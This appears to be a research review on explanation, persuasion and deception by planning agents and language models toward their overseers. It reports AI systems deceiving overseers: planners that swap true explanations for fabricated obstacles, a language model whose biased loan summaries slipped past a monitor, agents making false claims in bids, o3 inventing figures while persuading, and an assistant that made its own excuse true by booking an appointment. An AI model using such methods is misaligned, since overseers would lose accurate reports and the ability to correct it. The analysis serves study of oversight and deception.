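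The robot needs two true statements to explain its detour: the way from P16 to P17 is impassable, and the way from P2 to P3 is open. If the commander learns only that P2–P3 is open, they can see that the robot's route works but still think their own is better. If they learn only that P16–P17 is impassable, they will give up on their own route but still expect the robot's to fail. Once they know both, the robot's route is optimal on their map. The commander also wrongly believes that a door at P8 is locked, but the robot needn't mention it, because the route through that door is worse than the one it chose.

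*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a variant in which a rescuer's winding route takes more explaining. A teammate would have to know about every pile of rubble to understand the real reason for the route, but a single false statement about a door would also account for it.

### Explanations as steps in a plan

In model reconciliation, the agent chooses a plan first and then looks for an explanation. Expectation-aware planning does both at once by including explanations as actions in the plan. These are epistemic actions, meaning they change the overseer's mental model but not the physical environment. The plan must work both in the agent's model and in the overseer's mental model once the explanations have updated it.

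Sreedharan and colleagues translate this into a classical planning problem, much as Muise and colleagues compile nested beliefs into facts. For each fact p, they add a fact B(p), meaning that the overseer believes p. They also add a switch for each part of the mental model that an explanation can correct. Suppose a robot can move from P1 to P2 only if the way is clear, but the overseer thinks the robot can drive through debris. In the compiled problem, the move requires that the way is clear, that the robot is at P1, and that the overseer believes it is at P1. If the robot explains that it can't drive through debris, a switch turns on, and the move then also requires the overseer to believe that the way is clear. So the planner can never include a step that the overseer would consider impossible at that point.

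The method relies on several restrictions:

- all epistemic actions are public;
- beliefs have a modal depth of 1, so the planner doesn't represent what the overseer thinks the agent believes;
- each belief concerns a single literal, meaning one fact or its negation;
- the overseer believes every fact to be either true or false, and is never unsure;
- the agent knows everything the overseer believes.

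With these restrictions, finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, as it is in classical planning. The restrictions also rule out the coin-in-the-box scenario, which involves a secret peek, an undecided overseer and a false belief of depth 2. An agent can therefore explain its route through a building without being able to represent what its overseer thinks the agent knows.

Explanations have costs like any other action, so the planner can weigh talking against acting. In the building, most actions cost 10 and going through a door costs 20. The robot's route through P2 takes eight moves, costing 80. If each statement costs 1, the robot takes this route and makes both statements, for a total of 82. If each statement costs 100, the same plan would cost 280, so the robot goes through the door at P8 instead. This route costs 100 and needs only the statement about P16–P17, for a total of 200. The robot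 doesn't have to say that the door is unlocked, because the commander learns this when the robot opens it.

A plan that works in the mental model may still look wasteful, so the planner checks separately whether it is optimal there. If failing this check only adds a penalty, the robot goes through the door without saying anything, and the commander still thinks the route through P16 would have been better.

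Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with an approximate version of an earlier search through possible mental models. Across five standard domains, their method solved 39 of 75 problems and the earlier one solved 22. The earlier method did slightly better in one domain, one of those with the fewest differences between the models.

### Correcting mistakes about anyone's plan

An overseer can also be wrong about other people's plans or beliefs. In *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith use nested beliefs to find and correct such mistakes. In their example, Bob is in a hallway and wants a medical kit. Alice believes that the kit is in room B and that Bob believes it is in room A.

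Alice plans from the beliefs she attributes to Bob and predicts that he will go to room A and pick up the kit. She then works backwards through this plan to find the conditions under which it would succeed, written VALID(π, G) for a plan π and a goal G. Here, the conditions are that the kit is in room A and Bob is in the hallway. VALID(π, G) is an ordinary formula, so people can have beliefs about it. Alice believes that it is false and that Bob believes it is true.

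In general, agent i perceives a discrepancy with agent j about φ when Bᵢφ holds but BᵢBⱼφ doesn't. To resolve the one with Bob, Alice gives an epistemic planner the goal

B_Alice B_Bob ¬VALID(π, G) ∧ B_Alice ¬VALID(π, G).

The second half ensures that Alice's own view of the plan doesn't change. The planner's solution is for Alice to tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A. She can do this only if she believes what she says, so she cannot lie. Another assumption of the model is that Bob will trust her.

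The same method works for beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Suppose Mary believes the kit is in room B and wrongly thinks Bob believes this too. She will expect him to go there. Alice can correct her by saying that Bob believes the kit is in room A. Someone who oversees several agents could easily be in Mary's position, with correct beliefs about the task but a mistaken view of what one agent believes.

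Shvo and colleagues used the planner by Muise and colleagues to solve such problems in a range of domains. Average times ranged from 1.3 to 42 seconds for beliefs of depth 2, and from 2.3 to 59 seconds for depth 3. Each solution had one to three statements.

*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind (Appendix)* describes a later version of the method, which requires only that Alice and Bob end up agreeing about whether the plan will work. Alice can therefore also change the world to fit Bob's beliefs. In one problem, she is a robot and carries a package to where Bob thinks it is. In another, Bob wrongly believes that a door is closed, and Alice can either close it or tell him that it is open. Both solutions take one action, and the planner chose between solutions of equal length by taking the action listed first in its input file. Bob's belief about the door ends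 up true either way, but he learns that he was wrong only if Alice tells him. An overseer would often want to know about such a mistake, but the goal doesn't require Alice to reveal it.

### Studies with people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical study with the same main title as the 2017 paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations using maps of a damaged building. In the first experiment, 22 participants each explained 12 plans to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore produce minimal explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when they are free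 to say more.

The participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of other routes. In model reconciliation, the overseer has to make such comparisons.

In the second experiment, 27 participants acted as the overseer and were asked to judge, on each of 12 maps, whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation. They could also skip a map without losing points. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged the plan correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But all the plans worked and all the explanations were true. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether participants would have noticed a plan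 that was bound to fail, or whether their trust would have fallen if they had.

About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the plan was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of planning. The formal definition assumes an overseer who can find the optimal plan as reliably as the agent can, but a real overseer may need help with the reasoning even after learning all the facts.

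The experiment also measured how much plan cost rises when the robot meets expectations. On average, its optimal plans cost 5.5 and required 2.5 corrections to the map. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and required one correction. Plans that already looked optimal to the participant cost 16 and required no corrections.

Shvo and colleagues tested their method on 36 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who imagined they were medics with a virtual assistant. In the first task, participants received a false location for a supply tent and chose where to go from four options. The assistant then told them the true location, and the share who chose correctly rose from 0% to 97%.

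In the second task, participants predicted where a teammate would go. They wrongly believed that the teammate knew the tent's new location until the assistant told them otherwise. According to the paper's text, correct predictions then rose from 0 to 80%. The true figure is probably 72%, because the paper's statistics give an average of 0.72 and its test result matches 26 correct answers out of 36.

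The later version of the study had 40 participants, and the shares rose to 100% and 95%. The second scenario was simpler, and the assistant said the teammate's communication device was broken, instead of describing the teammate's beliefs. The appendix gives the share of correct predictions before this message as 0% in one sentence and 5% in another.

These are large effects, but the experimenters had misled the participants at the start, so almost nobody could have answered correctly without a correction. No comparison group received a different message. The results show that people use a relevant correction when they get one, but not how much better a planner is at choosing corrections than a simpler method, such as telling people everything that has changed.

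### When the agent doesn't know the mental model

The main objection to this approach is that the agent must already know what the overseer believes. The 2017 paper gives the agent the mental model. In the experiments, the researchers knew what participants believed because they had given them the outdated maps and false locations.

A true explanation can fail if the agent is wrong about the overseer's mental model. Suppose the robot in the building wrongly assumes that the commander knows P16–P17 is impassable. It will say only that P2–P3 is open, and the commander will still prefer the other route. The robot can't correct its assumption just by studying how the commander behaves. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a person's behaviour shows how they see the task themselves, which may differ from how they think the robot sees it.

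The book offers several replies. One is that an agent that knows which parts of the mental model it is unsure about can look for an explanation that works in every possible version of that model. With k uncertain parts there are 2ᵏ possible mental models, but the agent needs to check only the easiest, where every uncertain part makes the task easier, and the hardest, where every uncertain part makes it harder. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them. If no other plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in any of the others. In one version of the building search, the robot is unsure about four points, which gives sixteen possible mental models. Three statements make its plan optimal in all sixteen, but the commander already knows one of them.

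The agent can avoid such redundant statements by asking questions. For example, the robot might ask whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If the commander knows, the plan may already look optimal and need no explanation. However, the book acknowledges that using gaps in a person's knowledge to keep explanations short could count as lying by omission.

An agent with no estimate of the overseer's mental model can learn from other people's reactions. It collects their judgements of whether each step of a plan makes sense, given various pieces of information about the agent, and trains a model to predict these judgements. It then searches for the smallest set of statements after which every step should make sense. The agent never learns what the overseer believes, only which explanations are likely to satisfy them. This works only if the overseer is similar to the people who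 supplied the judgements.

The agent can also assume that the overseer has a simplified version of the agent's model, with certain facts missing. The overseer proposes an alternative plan, and if it wouldn't work, the agent reveals just enough of the missing facts to show why. This succeeds even if the overseer knows more than the agent assumed. If the overseer has false beliefs about those facts, the agent can still show that the alternative fails, but the agent's own plan may continue to look impossible to the overseer. The overseer then has to ask about the steps that seem wrong, and the agent explains them one by one.

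## The case that explanation and deception are one computation

In model reconciliation, every correction to the overseer's mental model must come from the agent's own model of the task. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) shows that the search works just as well without this condition, because a false correction can make the agent's plan look optimal as easily as a true one. On this view, an honest agent and a lying one run the same program and differ only in which corrections the program may consider.

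### From explanation to persuasion

Chakraborti and Kambhampati remove the constraint in stages. The first stage produces what they call a lie of omission, in which the agent falsely denies something that is in its own model rather than staying silent about it. Formally, an empty model replaces the agent's model Mₐ as the target of the corrections, so the agent can only remove statements from the mental model.

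The Fetch robot shows how this can help. Suppose the overseer knows that the robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, but doesn't know that tucking does both. The robot's plan to tuck and then move seems to lack a step. The robot can make the plan look optimal by truthfully saying that tucking lowers its torso, or by falsely saying that it can move with its torso raised. The lie works because the overseer would not doubt the plan if they didn't know that the torso had to be lowered.

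In a lie of commission, the agent can also add things that aren't in its own model, so it has far more possibilities to search through than when it tells the truth. It can also invent facts and actions that appear in neither model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest using a database of related words to come up with plausible new actions, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using a large language model.

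The last stage drops the agent's model altogether. The persuasion process takes only the mental model Mₒ and a plan π, and looks for a changed mental model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

The plan no longer has to be good. For example, a robot that wasted an hour could search for a version of the map in which that hour was necessary.

| Process | Input | Permitted changes to the mental model | Must the plan be optimal for the agent? |
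|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reconciliation | Mₐ, Mₒ, π | only towards Mₐ | yes |
| Lie of omission | an empty model, Mₒ, π | only removals | yes |
| Lie of commission | any other target model, Mₒ, π | removals and additions | yes |
| Persuasion process | Mₒ, π | any | no |

A truthful explanation is therefore one possible result of the persuasion process. The last row neither rules it out nor favours it.

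### One false statement in place of two true ones

Chakraborti and Kambhampati illustrate these definitions with a robot in a damaged building. Its supervisor, Dave, is outside with the original blueprint and asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans to go through the pump and fan room. Dave asks why, since the blueprint shows direct routes from the engine room to the pool.

Rubble blocks these routes in two places. The shortest true explanation reports both piles, because Dave would still prefer a direct route if he knew about only one of them. But the direct routes all go through the same door, so the robot can rule them out with a single false statement:

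- There is no door between the engine room and the pool. This is a lie of omission, since the robot denies part of its own model.
- Rubble blocks the door. This is a lie of commission, since the robot makes up an obstacle.
- A Wumpus, a monster from a well-known AI puzzle, is in the area. This is a lie of commission that adds something neither model contained.

The distinction between the first two kinds depends on how the programmer wrote the model. If the model contains the fact "the door is clear", the robot can close the door by removing that fact. If it contains only facts about obstacles, the robot has to add one to close the door.

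After any of these false statements, the robot's route is optimal on Dave's map, just as it is after the true explanation, so the formal test for a complete explanation can't distinguish them. The difference could show in Dave's later decisions, because a false statement may lead him to send other people the long way round to avoid a door that works. The true explanation also leaves his map incomplete, but everything it adds is correct.

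Sreedharan and colleagues describe a similar overlap for actions. A plan is legible if it shows an observer which of several goals the agent is pursuing, and obfuscating if it leaves several goals possible. One algorithm computes both kinds of plan by tracking what the observer could infer from each step. The two computations differ only in the test for a finished plan and the heuristic that guides the search.

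A single plan can do both. In one of their examples, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, so there are six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but a hostile observer can't. If the truck loads both packages at factory A, the friendly observer knows which pair it is delivering, while the hostile observer still considers all six possible. If it loads one package at each factory, the friendly observer can only narrow the delivery to four pairs. The hostile observer ends up uncertain rather than mistaken. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, deception requires the agent to make a wrong goal look more likely than the right one, and for that it needs a model of how the observer infers goals from behaviour.

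### Truthful, lying and misleading announcements

The persuasion process assumes that overseers believe whatever the agent tells them. Dave believes in the Wumpus. EFP3.0, a successor to the EFP planners, takes more account of the listener. Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023), in *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, describe it as the first epistemic planner that can include untruthful announcements in its plans. It distinguishes three kinds of announcement by the speaker's attitude to the announced formula φ:

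- In a truthful announcement, the speaker believes φ.
- In a lying announcement, the speaker believes that φ is false, written Bₐ¬φ.
- In a misleading announcement, the speaker has no opinion, written ¬(Bₐφ ∨ Bₐ¬φ).

"Misleading" here refers only to statements whose truth the speaker is unsure of. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) calls making such statements bluffing.

All three definitions depend on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true, so a sincere speaker can be wrong and a liar can tell the truth by accident. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the accidental truth with Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo, believes that his comrade is hiding at his family's house but tells the interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade really is there, and they kill him. EFP3.0's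 update for truthful announcements cannot represent sincere mistakes, because its precondition is that φ is true, not that the speaker believes φ.

Icard and colleagues also show that modeling lies in formal communication generally means relaxing a constraint. FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents, requires a speaker to believe what it asserts, so modeling a lie means relaxing this requirement. The requirement is also hard to enforce because other agents can't inspect the speaker's beliefs.

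Pham and colleagues use the coin in the box as an example. The coin is tails up, and one of three agents wants to learn this and make the other two believe the opposite. It can signal both of them to look at the box, then open it, peek, and announce that the coin is heads up. On problems of this type, EFP3.0 took 0.6, 4.5 and 36 seconds to find plans of four, five and six steps.

To predict whether a lie will work, EFP3.0 attaches conditions to the links between events. Suppose the overseer hears the agent announce φ, which the agent believes to be false. The two most important possible events are one that can occur only if φ is true and one that can occur only if φ is false.

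- If the overseer is unsure about φ and has no reason to think the agent disbelieves it, their only link leads to the event in which φ is true. They come to believe φ.
- If the overseer already believes that φ is false, their only link between these two leads to the event in which φ is false. Their opinion doesn't change.
- If the overseer is unsure about φ but believes that the agent thinks it false, written BₒBₐ¬φ, they have links to both events. The announcement rules out neither possibility, so they remain unsure.

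The third condition for a misleading announcement is that the overseer believes the agent has no opinion. In both cases, the overseer sees through the speaker and so is not persuaded.

These rules give a strange result when the overseer is wrong about what the agent knows. After the secret peek, the overseer believes that the agent doesn't know which side of the coin is up. If the agent now announces heads when it saw tails, the announcement is a lie, and under the rule for lies the overseer will believe it. If the agent had never peeked, the same announcement would be misleading, and under the rule for misleading announcements the overseer would remain unsure. But in both cases the overseer has the same beliefs and hears the same words, and a sensible overseer would ask how the agent could know.

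### The depth a lie needs

Expectation-aware planning shows that explanation can work at depth one, because the planner assumes the overseer will accept each statement. EFP3.0's rule for truthful announcements also leaves out the listener's view of the speaker. Its rule for lies includes that view, because a lie can fail when the overseer believes that the agent believes φ is false (BₒBₐ¬φ), which is a depth-two belief.

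In van Ditmarsch's logic, a successful lie also creates a belief of depth 2. The listener comes to believe φ and to believe that the speaker believes φ. The update removes the listener's links to every world in which the speaker doesn't believe φ. Suppose the listener considers two worlds possible, one where φ is true and one where it is false, and believes that the speaker knows which is actual. After the lie, the listener considers only the first world possible. But if the listener had also considered possible a third world, in which φ is false and the speaker wrongly believes it, that world would remain too, and the listener would believe that the speaker believes φ without believing φ.

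Van Ditmarsch also considers listeners who already believe the opposite of what they hear. One type believes the new statement and ends up with contradictory beliefs. Another ignores it. A third gives up enough old beliefs to accept the new one consistently. An agent that lies to an overseer who already has the right answer needs to know which type the overseer is.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) expresses the same dependence in probabilities. Let b(s) be the listener's belief that the state is s, and let π̂(a | s) be how likely the listener thinks the speaker is to make statement a in that state. After hearing a, the listener's new belief is

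b′(s) ∝ π̂(a | s) b(s).

For example, an overseer might start out thinking a coin is equally likely to be heads up or tails up. If they expect the agent to say "heads" 95% of the time when the coin is heads up and 5% of the time when it is tails up, hearing "heads" raises their belief in heads from 50% to 95%. If they expect the agent to say "heads" either way, their belief stays at 50%.

This formula also applies to true statements, so a suspicious overseer will discount an honest explanation too. Explanation looks simpler than deception partly because planners such as the expectation-aware one assume that the overseer trusts the agent. The two still differ, because a lie fails when the overseer believes the agent thinks otherwise, and that belief is correct if the agent is lying but mistaken if it is honest. An overseer who is right about what the agent believes will therefore reject its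 lies for that reason, but not its sincere statements. This means that a lying agent has to keep track of what the overseer thinks the agent knows, while an honest one benefits from being well understood.

Restricting a planner to depth one would be a weak safeguard, however. The persuasion process needs only one level, and the agent's lies would still succeed with any overseer who happened to trust it, though the agent couldn't predict which overseers would see through them. Adding the second level also isn't difficult, since most planners for nested belief already handle depth two.

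### When people accept white lies

Cates and Sreedharan (2026) have adapted model reconciliation to an agent that misleads its supervisor and tested it on people. Chakraborti and Kambhampati had earlier asked, in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), whether people would find such behaviour acceptable. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined a two-member team searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group of 49 people had a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate, and a third group of 48 judged their own behaviour towards a robot teammate.

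All three groups considered the same three cases:

- **Belief shaping.** One team member falsely says that an area has already been searched, so that the other will go and search somewhere else.
- **A white lie.** One team member explains a winding route by falsely saying that a door is blocked, instead of listing every pile of rubble.
- **Changing the environment.** One team member lacks the key to a door and blocks the other's path, so that the other has to open it. The other's route becomes longer, and nobody says anything.

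For each case, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour was fine because it helped the team, and whether it would still be fine if the teammate was likely to find out.

People were split on belief shaping, and the risk of discovery made little difference. More people accepted the white lie, including about 60% of those with a robot teammate. When the teammate was likely to find out, only the group lying to a robot still had a majority in favor. Reactions to changing the environment were mixed with a human teammate. Support was higher when a robot did it, and about 60% when someone did it to a robot. This last case is hard to interpret because people were asked about providing "untrue information", which it didn't involve.

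Overall, the answers clustered at both ends of the scale. They were almost identical whether a human or a robot was misleading a human, and clearly more favourable only when a robot was being misled. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* summarised the findings as "public perception is positive toward AI lying for the greater good". This is too optimistic for oversight, where the relevant participants are those who judged a robot misleading a human. The questions also stated that the lie would help. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a real agent might have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something, and that people may forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie that goes wrong.

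Participants were more positive when the agent explained its route by saying that two parts of the building aren't connected, which was true but wasn't how it had chosen the route. With a human teammate, over half approved and 15% objected, and support was higher in the other two groups. People seem to care more about whether an explanation is true than about whether it gives the agent's actual reasons, but an overseer needs those reasons to know what the agent will do next.

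### Whether deception has to be programmed

Chakraborti and Kambhampati respond to concern about their result by saying the deceptive behaviours they describe are never accidental, because someone must program them explicitly. Kambhampati told ASU News that because people build these systems, "we can control when they can and cannot fabricate".

This is largely right for hand-built planners. In truthful reconciliation, the programmer lists the permitted corrections, and the search can choose only from that list. EFP3.0 can lie only because its designers wrote update rules for lying and the person who describes a problem includes the announcements. Removing the constraint may be a small change to the code, but the planner can't make that change itself.

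Chakraborti and Kambhampati allow one exception, for the omissions that keep a minimal explanation short. Nobody has to program these omissions separately, because they result from asking for the shortest explanation.

Their example suggests a second exception. The robot could climb over the rubble and take the route Dave expects, so that he never learns his map is wrong. Its real goal might be to sit by the pool, with the photo as a cover. The plan would look right to Dave for the wrong reasons, even if the robot said nothing false. The formal definition of a plan that meets expectations allows this, although someone would still have to give the robot that goal.

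The reply is weaker when a system learns what to say from people's reactions, because the programmer then specifies a measure of success rather than a list of permitted statements. If false statements satisfy people better, the search will favour them unless a separate rule excludes them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, acknowledge that explanations produced without an explicit mental model may be satisfying to users rather than true.

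Trained language models have no such list, but they still make false statements that nobody programmed. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts from a client that couldn't check their claims. Another model compared the bids with the facts. It found at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of each model's single-round sessions, even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised this only to between 90% and 98%. The instructions made winning the sole aim, which gave the models a reason to deceive, but *AgentDecept* (2026) also found deceptive reports from leading models on routine tasks that didn't call for lying.

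Forbidding deception doesn't reliably prevent it either. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that telling agents to report problems truthfully made them mislead users much less often, but didn't stop them completely.

A rule that permitted only true statements would not prevent all deception. In one experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), an assistant had a reason to keep its user, Alice, off a task because she preferred to avoid a colleague. It accepted another appointment for her and then said that she was booked. When Alice had no such preference, it asked to move the appointment and took the task for her. The assistant had made its excuse true by accepting the appointment, so the statement would pass a check against the assistant's own model of the facts.

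It is less clear which of these statements are lies, because the definitions of lying in EFP3.0 and van Ditmarsch depend on what the speaker believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's beliefs are unstable and depend heavily on context. A false claim in a bid could be a lie, a bluff or a sincere mistake. Any of these contradicts the reply that an agent will mislead people only if someone has built it to do so.

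## The case that misleading an overseer needs no planning over beliefs

A trained system may be able to mislead a monitor without representing what the monitor believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and these summaries got past the monitor while still leading to biased decisions.

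An epistemic planner could find this strategy by predicting what the monitor would conclude from each possible summary, but the trained model may just have learned a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The monitor misses the bias in either case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers a habit more likely because the task was so narrow, though only further tests could settle the question.

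Training on human feedback can reward whatever convinces people, whether or not the system represents why it convinces them. If habits learned this way are enough to mislead an overseer, the ability to plan over beliefs is a poor gauge of how well a system can deceive. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game that helps to separate the two abilities. It measures planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's beliefs and goals to plan how to change them.

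The Sally-Anne task doesn't measure planning over beliefs. One can predict that Sally will look in the basket from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to her. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of prediction associative theory of mind and argues that a language model can persuade people by association alone.

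### A game of selective disclosure

In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal may increase, decrease or have no effect on the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, four of which the target doesn't know. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three attributes, and prefers the proposal whose known effects best suit these values.

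The persuader loses if it tells the target nothing or everything. Suppose the target initially prefers proposal C and the persuader wants it to choose A. The persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety and control. But if the target also learns that B speeds up development and increases public trust, it will choose B. A target that chooses A has therefore missed an option that suits it better. In the 2025 version, persuaders couldn't make false statements about the proposals, so they had to win by choosing which truths to tell. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition.

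A persuader can also win by luck. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are ruinous, and the target already knows the other five. If a persuader states n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. Moore and colleagues point out that a rule of thumb might beat this baseline without any model of the target's mind.

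In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find these things out by asking.

### A bot that ignores rhetoric

The target in the first experiment was a bot that believed every fact it heard, answered questions truthfully, and volunteered nothing. It chose the best proposal given what it knew, and only relevant facts could change its choice. If two proposals were equally good, it kept the one it had preferred first. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each incoming message as stating facts, asking about the bot's knowledge or values, or neither, and the bot replied from a script.

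Moore and colleagues compared 124 people, who played about 200 games in each condition, with several language models, mainly o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%. o1-preview won 18% or 10%, depending on which of the paper's comparisons one uses, and did not do significantly better than a 10% baseline. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

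The 2026 paper repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI model, and reused the human results. o3 won 65% of its games in the revealed condition but only 6% in the hidden one. In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts. Moore and colleagues conclude that people found out what the bot knew and wanted before choosing what to tell it, while o3 stated facts without knowing which ones would help.

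### Human targets

In two further experiments, the bot was replaced as the target by people, who could respond to rhetoric, volunteer information and change their minds about what mattered. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 | Games analysed (human / o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | hidden | 29% | 6% | 202 / about 200 |
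| Rational bot | revealed | 22% | 65% | 199 / about 200 |
| Person with assigned values | hidden | 34% | 51% | 44 / 43 |
| Person with assigned values | revealed | 35% | 66% | 62 / 35 |
| Person with their own values | hidden | 37% | 43% | 57 / 23 |
| Person with their own values | revealed | 54% | 94% | 48 / 18 |

The second experiment had 152 participants. Targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the hidden condition, o3 wasn't told what targets knew and wanted. It still did far better than chance, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders, 51% to 34%, wasn't statistically significant in this condition (p = 0.10), but its lead in the revealed condition was significant (p = 0.005). So the experiment shows that o3 could persuade people without this information, but not that it was better at this than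 human persuaders.

Moore and colleagues then calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. The information people volunteered can't be the whole explanation, because if persuaders had used it to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too.

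Some of the difference comes from how the bot handled ties. Human targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in the remaining 19%. A person who saw two equally good options could pick the one the persuader wanted, and that option was sometimes better for both of them than the target's first choice. Success in this game therefore shows that the persuader influenced a decision, but the target may have gained from changing their mind.

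The third experiment, with 79 participants, used values that the targets themselves had reported in a survey. o3 again had a clear lead only in the revealed condition, where it won 17 of 18 games. This lead was significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.013) but narrowly missed significance afterwards (p = 0.051).

Both experiments with human targets excluded many games. In the second, 47 of 413 games were unfinished, and in another 182 the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned values, which left 184. In the third, 52 of 422 were unfinished and 224 failed the same check, which left 146. The check removed about three-quarters of o3's finished games in the third experiment. Restoring the games that failed it makes o3's lead in that experiment's hidden condition significant, even after correction. So the exclusions don't seem to have created o3's advantage, although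 the restored games may include targets who favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

It isn't clear what made o3 persuasive. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded by flooding conversations with information, but their analysis provides little support for this. In the second experiment, stating more facts had no clear effect on success, longer messages were associated with less success, and o3's advantage remained after accounting for both.

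Inventing details may also have helped o3. In one published conversation about school meals, it claimed that extra menu options would cause 15–20% food waste. In another about ocean energy, it said that 2% of project revenue would go towards restoring kelp beds and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal increased, decreased or didn't affect each attribute, so o3 had made up these details. The experiments counted statements about the listed effects, so we can't tell how often o3 invented others or how much this helped.

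### Finding out beliefs and using them

The results with the bot also fit a narrower explanation, that o3's main difficulty may be finding out what the target knows and wants. In the hidden condition, a persuader has to do this before it can work out which facts will change the target's choice. o3's 65% in the revealed condition shows that it can often do the second step. Planners that use model reconciliation have a similar limitation, since they usually need someone to supply the overseer's mental model.

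Despite failing in the hidden condition, o3 may therefore still be able to plan over a target's beliefs when it is given them. Its wins in the revealed condition don't show that it uses a causal model, since it could also win by matching the facts it has to the target's listed preferences.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. o3 may have trouble with multi-step planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what. It may also rely on cooperative cues that the bot never gave, because its training data consists mostly of conversations between people who are trying to understand each other. The classifier, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that stated facts, which the bot would then not have registered. But the same classifier processed the revealed games, so its errors probably don't explain why o3 won 65% of those and only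 6% of the others.

Whatever the explanation, someone who had tested o3 only on the bot in the hidden condition would have judged o3 less persuasive than an ordinary person. That judgment would be wrong for many kinds of oversight, because overseers reveal what they know and want when they give instructions, ask questions and make corrections.

A careful overseer may be harder for a system like o3 to persuade. Moore and colleagues expect people to do better than o3 with targets who examine arguments closely, but they haven't tested this. The bot is a poor stand-in for such an overseer because, although rhetoric didn't sway it, it believed every fact it heard and never asked what the persuader had left out.

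### Evidence from other models

o3 dates from April 2025, so its failure with the bot may say little about current models. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found stronger signs of reasoning about others in GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that year. They tested it in two games where a player does well by predicting what the opponent expects.

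In the first game, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the choices. The model that best fit both GPT-5 and people assumes that players also predict how their own choices will affect the opponent's behaviour. The fit was imperfect, since simulated players based on this model changed their choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

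The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did worse.

This is good evidence against the idea that language models can use beliefs only when someone states them, because GPT-5 had to infer its opponents' strategies from their moves. But both games have few possible moves and give feedback after every round. A model that excels at them may still fail to ask the right questions in a conversation. The fitted models also describe patterns of choices, and different internal processes could produce the same patterns.

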